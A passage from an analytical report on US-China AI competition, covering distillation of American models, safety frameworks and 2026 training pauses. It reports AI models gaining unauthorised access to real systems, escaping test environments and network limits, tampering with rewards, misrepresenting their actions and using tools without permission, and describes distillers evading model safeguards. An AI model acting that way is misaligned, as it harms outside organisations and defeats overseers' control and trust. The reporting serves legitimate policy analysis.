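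So far the export controls have preserved a large US lead in computing power but a much smaller one in models. 80,000 Hours cites researchers who estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, roughly twice the gap that 80,000 Hours finds in tests. Chinese developers must be making up the difference with something other than chips.

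## Training data and learning from rivals' models

China's models are closer to the frontier than its chips would suggest, possibly because Chinese developers get some of their most useful training data from American models. People used to say that China had more data than anyone else because of its huge population and surveillance system, but that doesn't explain much about language models.

### The old claim about Chinese data

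In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people used their phones to shop, pay and travel, and the police had a vast network of cameras.

Government surveillance data gave Chinese companies an advantage in face recognition. A developer trains a face recognition system on many pictures of the same people, taken from different angles and in poor light, until it can tell whether two pictures show the same face. Police cameras and identity records are ideal sources of such pictures. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese companies whose police contracts gave them more surveillance data later produced more software, including for commercial customers.

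Language models mostly need text, so camera footage of a railway station doesn't help them write programs or prove theorems. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Chinese and American developers therefore pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. A lot of Chinese writing is also inside apps such as WeChat and Rednote, which block outside programs from copying it and whose owners have little reason to share it. DeepSeek can't use what people write on WeChat, though Tencent, which owns the app, may be able to.

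Pre-training has also become a smaller part of the work. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 7% by late 2026, while post-training would rise from about 5% to 55%. Post-training depends on specialised data, such as experts' worked solutions, and on practice tasks, such as repairing a program, in which a checker scores the model's result.

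Developers buy much of this material. Qian describes the Chinese industry that produces it as very young compared with America's. According to ChinaTalk, American laboratories pay a premium for the newest tasks and datasets, which suppliers often sell to more buyers at much lower prices some months later. A company in any country that is slightly behind can therefore save money by waiting for prices to fall.

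The old claim that China has a data advantage may be more accurate for robots. Recordings of machines doing physical work are scarce, and China's many industrial robots could supply them. But that would mainly help China use AI in its factories rather than build the best language model.

### What the law lets developers use

Developers copy large numbers of books, articles and web pages to train models, and many of these contain personal information. A country with permissive laws could in theory attract developers who want to avoid lawsuits.

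| Place | Copyrighted works | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Developers may copy them for data analysis, even for profit, unless this unreasonably harms the owner | Sensitive data generally requires consent |
| European Union | Commercial developers may copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner opts out | Developers need a legal basis, and people can object |
| United States | Courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use | No general federal privacy law |
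| China | No explicit exception for AI training | Consent is the usual requirement, with some exceptions |

Japan's exception is Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019. It covers copying for purposes other than enjoying the work itself, and owners can't simply opt out. But 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs suggests that the exception may not cover copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis, or training a model specifically to reproduce someone's works.

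The EU's opt-out comes from its 2019 copyright directive. Under the AI Act, developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data, even if they trained the model elsewhere. Data-protection law is a separate obstacle. In 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator objected. It started in 2025, after giving users a way to refuse.

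American law is less predictable. In June 2025 one federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Another judge ruled for Meta in the same week but thought authors could win a similar case with better evidence that AI-generated books hurt their sales. Earlier that year, a third judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, which used a competitor's legal summaries to build a search tool. These were trial-court decisions, so they don't bind other courts.

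China's 2023 rules on generative AI require developers to use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal data where the law demands it. They apply to services for the public, not to research that stays inside a company. They also forbid content that threatens state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should reject a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful by the government's definition. These requirements add work that American developers don't have.

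There is little evidence that any of these laws has changed where companies train frontier models. Japan has one of the most permissive copyright laws but is far from the frontier, while the United States leads despite the billion-dollar settlement there. Chips, electricity and staff seem to matter much more. The Chinese engineers who carried their data to Malaysia, for example, went there for Nvidia chips. Training abroad can still help a company in court. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim over the training of an image generator because it couldn't show that the training had happened there.

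### What a student model learns

Developers can also get training data from another company's model, through distillation. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, explained that the amount of high-quality data strongly affects how advanced a model becomes, so researchers look for ways to generate it automatically. Distillation usually works like this:

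1. The developer sends a stronger model, called the teacher, a large number of tasks and saves its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
2. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running each program against a set of tests.
3. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text piece by piece, much as in pre-training.

The student model learns from the teacher's outputs how to break a problem into steps, when to use a tool and how to notice a mistake. It doesn't get the teacher's weights, and it must already be good enough to imitate those outputs.

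DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares two ways of training a much smaller model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47.0% on the 2024 mathematics competition. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6%, close to R1's own 79.8%, without repeating R1's expensive training. DeepSeek's researchers thought that going further would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

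A developer can also use a rival's model to grade its own model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude, Anthropic's model, in this way for reinforcement learning. The model being trained then learns from its own attempts, so it isn't limited to copying Claude's answers. DeepSeek also had Claude write acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics. Chinese content rules create a demand for such data.

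### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this ban and collect over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's reply. In September, a longer Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described campaigns by seven Chinese developers.

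| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
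| MiniMax | 13 million | Not given | Not given |
| SenseTime | None | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two senators. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. This period overlaps with the one covered by the September count, so the totals can't be added. The daily average rose from about 640,000 in the first count to about 1.6 million in the second. Either Alibaba greatly increased its use of Claude or Anthropic got better at detecting it.

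The companies mostly used proxy services, which open accounts under false names and resell access. Some also bought conversations that these services had recorded. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in ten days, so people who thought they were using its Kimi model were reading Claude's answers. One of these users was probably connected to the Chinese military and uploaded surveillance data. The Chinese government has its own reason to dislike the practice, because it sends sensitive Chinese information to an American company.

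These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and other records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA also accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Five of the six are on Anthropic's list.

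ByteDance is on neither list, although it made the best Chinese model on the Arena in March 2026. Its absence doesn't prove that it doesn't distil. But Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, reasonably objects to generalising from accusations against some companies to the whole country.

### The Chinese reply

Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the June letter. The Chinese government responded after the White House accused Moonshot in July. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Moonshot released K3 about five weeks after Fable 5, so Fable probably contributed to at most the last stages of K3's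 training. Moonshot could have learned from older Claude models for much longer.

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published five days later, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and a double standard. To suggest that Chinese models are original, it argued that they come out very soon after American ones, but a company that copied each new American model would also release its own soon afterwards. The ministry added that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, but did not name any.

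The charge of a double standard has some merit. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate training method, and it paid $1.5 billion over books it had allegedly taken from pirate libraries. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critique from Fudan University, likewise objects to Americans treating a common industry technique as theft. But an American company that trains on an openly licensed Chinese model is following the licence, while opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud regardless of how the answers are used.

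The law against distillation itself is fairly weak. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls don't cover distillation. Copyright is unlikely to help either, because text written by a model alone generally has no copyright in the United States. That leaves fraud law and Anthropic's terms of service, which are hard to enforce against a company in Beijing.

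### Blocking the copying

American companies can do more by changing what their models reveal. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests. Anthropic has early evidence that its measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts, and now do so in under 1%.

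These figures come from the companies themselves. Even a 90% cut might leave a lot of data. It would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around the new measures.

Hiding the reasoning is less effective against distillation in programming. A customer's computer must receive Claude's edits and commands, so a distiller can record them, test the resulting program and keep whatever works. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved a lot.

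Distillers can also switch to another American model. Zhipu wanted examples of hacking, but Anthropic's safeguards on Fable made them hard to get. It turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. One developer's precautions may therefore do little unless its competitors adopt them too. Distillation matters for safety because a model trained on Claude's outputs doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the exchanges it learned from contained little about those subjects.

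Withholding a model is the surest way to prevent copying. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which aren't available to the public. Chinese models are also unusually weak at some of the tasks Mythos does best. Kimi K3, for example, failed every time it tried to turn a browser flaw into a working attack. One would expect this weakness if Chinese developers rely on models they can query, though a shortage of chips could also explain it.

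Withholding a model also affects honest customers. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June. Eleven days later, the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of safety and national security concerns, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The suspension was temporary, and by September Fable was Anthropic's best model on general sale. But foreign businesses that use American models have recently seen that they can lose access, which strengthens the case for an open model that nobody can switch off.

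### How many months is distillation worth?

The best-known estimate of distillation's effect comes from the Institute for Progress. The Institute calculates that, at past rates of progress, the 16-fold American advantage in laboratories' compute should keep the United States about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

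These numbers fit a simple rule, in which each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same amount of time:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A sixteen-to-one ratio is four doublings, which gives a lead of 13 months. With four times as many chips, China would face a four-to-one ratio, or two doublings, and the lead would be 6.5 months.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

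- The ratio really is 16 to one. At seven to one, the ratio for chips located in the two countries, the same rule gives about nine months. That is already close to the measured gap, so distillation would have little left to explain. The laboratory ratio is still the better guide here.
- Capabilities continue to improve with compute as they have in the past, and Chinese laboratories use their compute about as efficiently as American ones.
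- Evidence from a few experiments applies to today's campaigns. One important source is DeepSeek's work on R1, in which the researchers had all of the teacher's reasoning and the students were small. A company that trains a very large model on Claude's partly hidden reasoning might gain less.

The main alternative explanation is that Chinese developers are more efficient. To make up 6.5 months, they would need to get about four times as much out of each chip as American laboratories do. This is conceivable, since DeepSeek's V3 needed far fewer chip-hours than Meta's Llama. But Meta wasn't the American leader, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable figures.

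ChinaTalk doubts that China has a lasting advantage of this kind. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that laboratories with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find at least as many improvements. American companies can also adopt whatever Chinese ones publish. These are good reasons to doubt a permanent fourfold advantage, but a temporary one could still account for a month or two.

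Chinese companies can also catch up by reading and experimenting. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models after OpenAI showed with o1 that it was possible, and they didn't necessarily need OpenAI's outputs to do it.

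The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a student model learned. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that data aimed at one skill can help a lot, but that the February campaigns probably had very mixed effects. Anthropic's counts of exchanges were more than ten times as high in September as in February, while measured gaps mostly stayed between six and eight months. Extra exchanges may bring less and less benefit, or Chinese companies may have needed them just to keep up as American compute grew.

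The 6.5-month estimate is probably a little high for distillation alone. If compute implies a lead of 13 months and the real gap is seven to nine, only four to six months remain to explain, unless other weaknesses are holding Chinese developers back. Published methods, cheaper data, theft and China's own improvements also account for part of that difference. ChinaTalk thinks fast-following as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because fast-following includes all these ways of learning from the leader.

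The new safeguards should provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. If they remove at least 90% of the data and Chinese models still keep pace through 2027, distillation can't have mattered as much as the Institute for Progress thinks. If the gap widens, the result will be harder to interpret, because the November rule on rented chips could also have widened it.

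## What developers have done under competition

Competition has clearly weakened leading American developers' safety promises, but its effect on their conduct is less clear. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training after serious incidents, although each risked falling behind the other. The evidence also suggests that competitive pressure comes from American rivals at least as much as from Chinese ones.

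### How safety frameworks treat rivals

Most leading American developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each capability requires. Anthropic's original 2023 framework required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer.

Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of the framework, separates the precautions the company plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

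- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It will then wait until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

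Neither promise covers the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone in that case, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it weakened its pledge because it expected such competition.

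Competition wasn't the only reason Anthropic changed its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The old pledge was also less firm than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

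In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a clause in its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to lower its safety requirements in an area of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. High systems have capabilities that significantly increase an existing threat, and Critical systems have capabilities that create a new one. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system without comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

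These conditions are fairly sensible. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same requests. But OpenAI's minimum standard still depends on the least careful developer, because OpenAI only has to remain somewhat more careful than that developer. Critics of the framework singled out this clause when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's safety advisers also consider other companies' models in ordinary release decisions, where the duty to announce a change doesn't clearly apply.

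Google DeepMind has no separate clause of this kind, but it considers rivals when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) states, for example, that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. The company can also accept its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

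| Developer | Operative words | Rivals covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Any competitor |
| OpenAI | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | Any frontier developer |
| Google DeepMind | "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" | Anyone with a public model |

None of these clauses names China or any other country. The first company to end Anthropic's significant lead would probably be American. In the Arena scores of March 2026, OpenAI was about three months behind Anthropic, and the best Chinese model was about five months behind. The old pledge would therefore be no easier to keep if China left the race. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still included the appendix on competitors.

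China is more relevant to the clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because a powerful Chinese open model is the most obvious example of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. An American open model would also count.

### Less time for testing

Some evidence suggests that competition has also shortened safety testing. By April 2025, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers just days for some safety evaluations, compared with several months for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, and the rivals it named, Meta, Google and xAI, are all American.

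Shortening a safety review doesn't necessarily make it worse in the same proportion. OpenAI now runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and adds slower investigations, such as work with human experts, only where they seem necessary. But automated tests are suited to problems a company already knows how to test for. They are less likely to reveal unexpected dangers, which extra months with a model can help find.

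Anthropic has published better evidence of how speed can undermine safety. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company produced practice tasks for reinforcement learning faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and others were impossible to solve honestly. Automated monitors flagged many of these tasks, but a person had to review each warning, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct ones. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

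In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks and restored those tasks only after fixing them. It suspects that faults it missed contributed to incidents that summer in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

To test this explanation, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and offered advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment used a high concentration of bad tasks, so it exaggerates the effect of ordinary carelessness. But it shows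 how hurried training could plausibly lead to the kind of swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

Competition is a natural explanation for why Anthropic produced tasks so quickly, though the company doesn't say it was the cause. More time for testing before release might not have been enough to find the problems. In a later study of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks didn't reveal such serious faults in its models.

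### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

How developers acted after these incidents is the best evidence that competition doesn't rule out restraint. Right after the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

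On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at this level could find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules.

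Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 31 August. After its own incidents, it had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal cyber tests. It had also stopped the riskier practice tasks for several weeks, and some were still awaiting manual review. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments.

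OpenAI stopped again in September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 20 September, a model in training had exploited a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that finds internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

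Later that month OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its flagship. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that the model misrepresented its actions to users more often than earlier models and used outside tools without permission.

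OpenAI had partly created this problem by making the new model less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) that a model has to stay within its assignment without becoming negligent when it meets an obstacle. Customers pay for persistence, so commercial pressure can affect safety through a model's design as well as its release date.

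| When in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to practice tasks | Cheating and faulty tasks | About a month |
| July and August | Anthropic | Riskier practice tasks | Unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks |
| By mid-August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber skills | Two weeks |
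| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model got around network limits | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed safety tests | Still held back on 18 November |

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI writes that its new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total in dollars or days. The most precise figure is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running a model to produce answers) being monitored. This is a substantial expense, but it is much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total compute, the share that the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* might suggest.

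OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also gave Anthropic a competitive opportunity. News of the decision came on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 and just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow its releases.

Anthropic mostly gave up staff time, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it put most new product features on hold. Axios reports this together with the August pause, but Anthropic says the effort began in April and most teams had met their security targets by early summer. The company was therefore already giving up some commercial work for safety before the July incidents became public.

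OpenAI decided to pause in August even though Anthropic seemed unlikely to follow. Four days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the simple race model, a company shouldn't give up ground to a close rival. Anthropic had probably already paused some of its own training by then but hadn't told the public.

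Other pressures help explain why the companies accepted a pause. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors have reason to worry about a company whose product attacks other businesses. OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general and a Senate hearing on rogue AI. Competition for staff and investors can therefore favour caution, at least after a public accident.

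Amelia Glaese, who oversees research and safety at OpenAI, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that paused work would wait for as long as it took to meet the new requirements. That is better than a fixed delay, but OpenAI writes the requirements and decides when it has met them. Freedman expects market pressure to influence how long such pauses last.

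OpenAI also kept releasing powerful models. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after warning about the model's cyber skills. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Restricting access is a real precaution, and the model has helped defenders find serious flaws in Firefox and Linux. But in 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. In August 2026, when Astra might already have reached that level, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

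Outside checks are increasing. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra before release, and Anthropic plans to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, review its incidents. In its policy, Anthropic also promised an outside review of its risk reports for highly capable models, with the findings made public. These checks make a rushed decision harder to hide, but they don't give reviewers the power to stop a release.

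### Chinese developers

Chinese developers started out disclosing less but have recently become more careful. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about their systems. Western companies had made similar commitments earlier that year.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines that a model should never cross. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and American models on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, and found that none had crossed a red line. The framework is similar in substance to the American ones, but it is mainly a guide for other developers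 and doesn't oblige Alibaba or Moonshot to delay a release.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with published frameworks as of late 2025. Nine are American companies or belong to one, and the other three are from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. No Chinese company is on the list, although Zhipu had promised in 2024 to publish a framework.

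Developers have also rarely published test results. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), an opinion column from 1 December, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, apparently all Chinese. Only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. The figure probably makes the leading developers look worse than they are, since most of the releases are likely to be minor or specialised models. Some companies also publish safety results in technical papers, as DeepSeek did for R1.

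Thorbecke describes several recent changes:

- Tencent published an 81-page safety and capability report on its Hy4 model. It included independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages.
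- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Moonshot's decision is the most surprising, because it made its product worse at something customers might want while American companies were still far ahead in hacking. Tencent's report is the easiest for outsiders to examine. The DeepSeek assessment may have had less effect on safety. V4 Pro had been available since April, so if the assessment was as recent as the other measures, it came too late to influence the release.

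Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its best version closed, since it can charge for access. The Chinese government has announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, so companies may be trying to get ahead of new rules. Thorbecke thinks Beijing has little reason to tolerate machines that act on their own, because it wants control. All of these motives could make Chinese models safer, even if the companies would not have acted purely out of concern about catastrophe.

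The quick releases that ChinaTalk describes could be a sign that Chinese laboratories test less, but they are imperfect evidence of it. Chinese laboratories have good reason to hurry, because their models look less impressive after each new American release. They can also test their weaker models more quickly, and American companies may hold a model back to use it internally or because they lack the chips to serve it. Zhipu's new staged release suggests that the practice of releasing quickly may be changing.

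### Independent grades, Europe and Japan

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for controlling human-level AI, governance and openness. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range.

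These grades don't divide neatly by country. Meta and xAI operate under the same laws as Anthropic and have far more computing power than Zhipu, but the experts graded them about the same as Zhipu. This suggests that a company's leadership and culture matter a great deal. Companies also get higher grades for disclosing more, so the index may underrate a company that tests carefully and publishes little. The index predates the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's weaker pledge and the recent Chinese improvements.

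Mistral promised in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but METR's list doesn't include one. In 2025 Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework for models above a certain level of risk. Japanese developers have mostly relied on the voluntary Hiroshima code. NTT, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, for example, have published answers to a questionnaire about how they manage risk.

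The lack of detailed frameworks in Europe and Japan is partly understandable, because a developer whose model is a year behind the frontier has less to test for. Such a model is less likely to have a dangerous capability that others lack. But a company that builds on a Chinese or American open model still has to check what it has inherited, including whether any safeguards are missing.

### Rivals at home or abroad?

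American developers have reason to hurry because they compete with each other and with China. When a developer shortens a test or weakens a promise, that alone doesn't show which rivalry was responsible.

Most of the direct evidence is of competition among American companies. The Financial Times named American companies when it reported on shorter testing, and American companies are closest to ending any lead that Anthropic has. Neither OpenAI's August statement on its pauses nor Anthropic's mentions China. Company leaders discuss China much more when they address the government, as Zuckerberg did in 2018 and Amodei did in September. They may sincerely worry about China, but competition with China is also a more persuasive argument in Washington than the fear of losing customers to another American company.

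This evidence is far from conclusive. A company might leave China out of a public statement for diplomatic reasons. Chinese competition could also affect safety testing indirectly, by convincing officials not to require longer tests and so allowing American companies to hurry because of one another.

Researchers could learn more by comparing release dates, but they would also need to know when a developer finished training each model, how long it tested the model and which rivals had just released one. If tests became shorter after American releases but not after Chinese ones, competition among American companies would be the likelier cause. But companies rarely publish when they finish training a model, and releases often come close together. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 came out within weeks of each other, so a rushed OpenAI model that summer could have been a response to either.

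Chinese companies can't realistically compete for sales to the American military. If developers test products for the military just as hastily as products for the general public, they are probably responding to one another rather than to Chinese companies. Internal messages and board papers would be better evidence. The Florida lawsuit might make some of these documents public, but only OpenAI's.

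The November 2026 rule on rented chips should also help separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of domestic competition, because it weakens Chinese developers without directly changing the competition among American ones. If American companies start testing for longer as China falls further behind, fear of China was probably part of the reason they hurried. But the incidents of 2026 gave the same companies another strong reason to slow down, which makes the cause harder to judge. An agreement among American developers to wait before each release would provide the opposite test, because it would reduce domestic competition while leaving competition with China in place.

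## Whether one side could slow down and keep its lead

A modest American slowdown probably would not hand the lead to China. An agreement among American developers to wait before each release would also test this. The United States could give up some months of its lead and stay ahead, partly because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But deep cuts lasting more than about a year could use up the whole lead, so a longer slowdown would probably need China's agreement and some way to check that both countries were keeping it.

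### Limits on development and delays to release

In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined two kinds of American slowdown. Limits on development would restrict the compute that companies use for new models, or stop them from using AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk found that the United States would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Under release delays, companies would keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer safety tests. That would roughly preserve the lead and might widen it.

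ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader who blocks the wind. Its analysis builds on proposals by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought. In its view, most ideas for slowing down resemble one of the two cases it considers.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the employees' letter, gives four options for limiting development:

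1. Pause. Companies stop improving their frontier models for a while, including the ones they use internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their compute on serving customers.
2. Fix how companies divide their compute. At least 70% might go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work, so they would gain little by disguising ordinary research as safety research.
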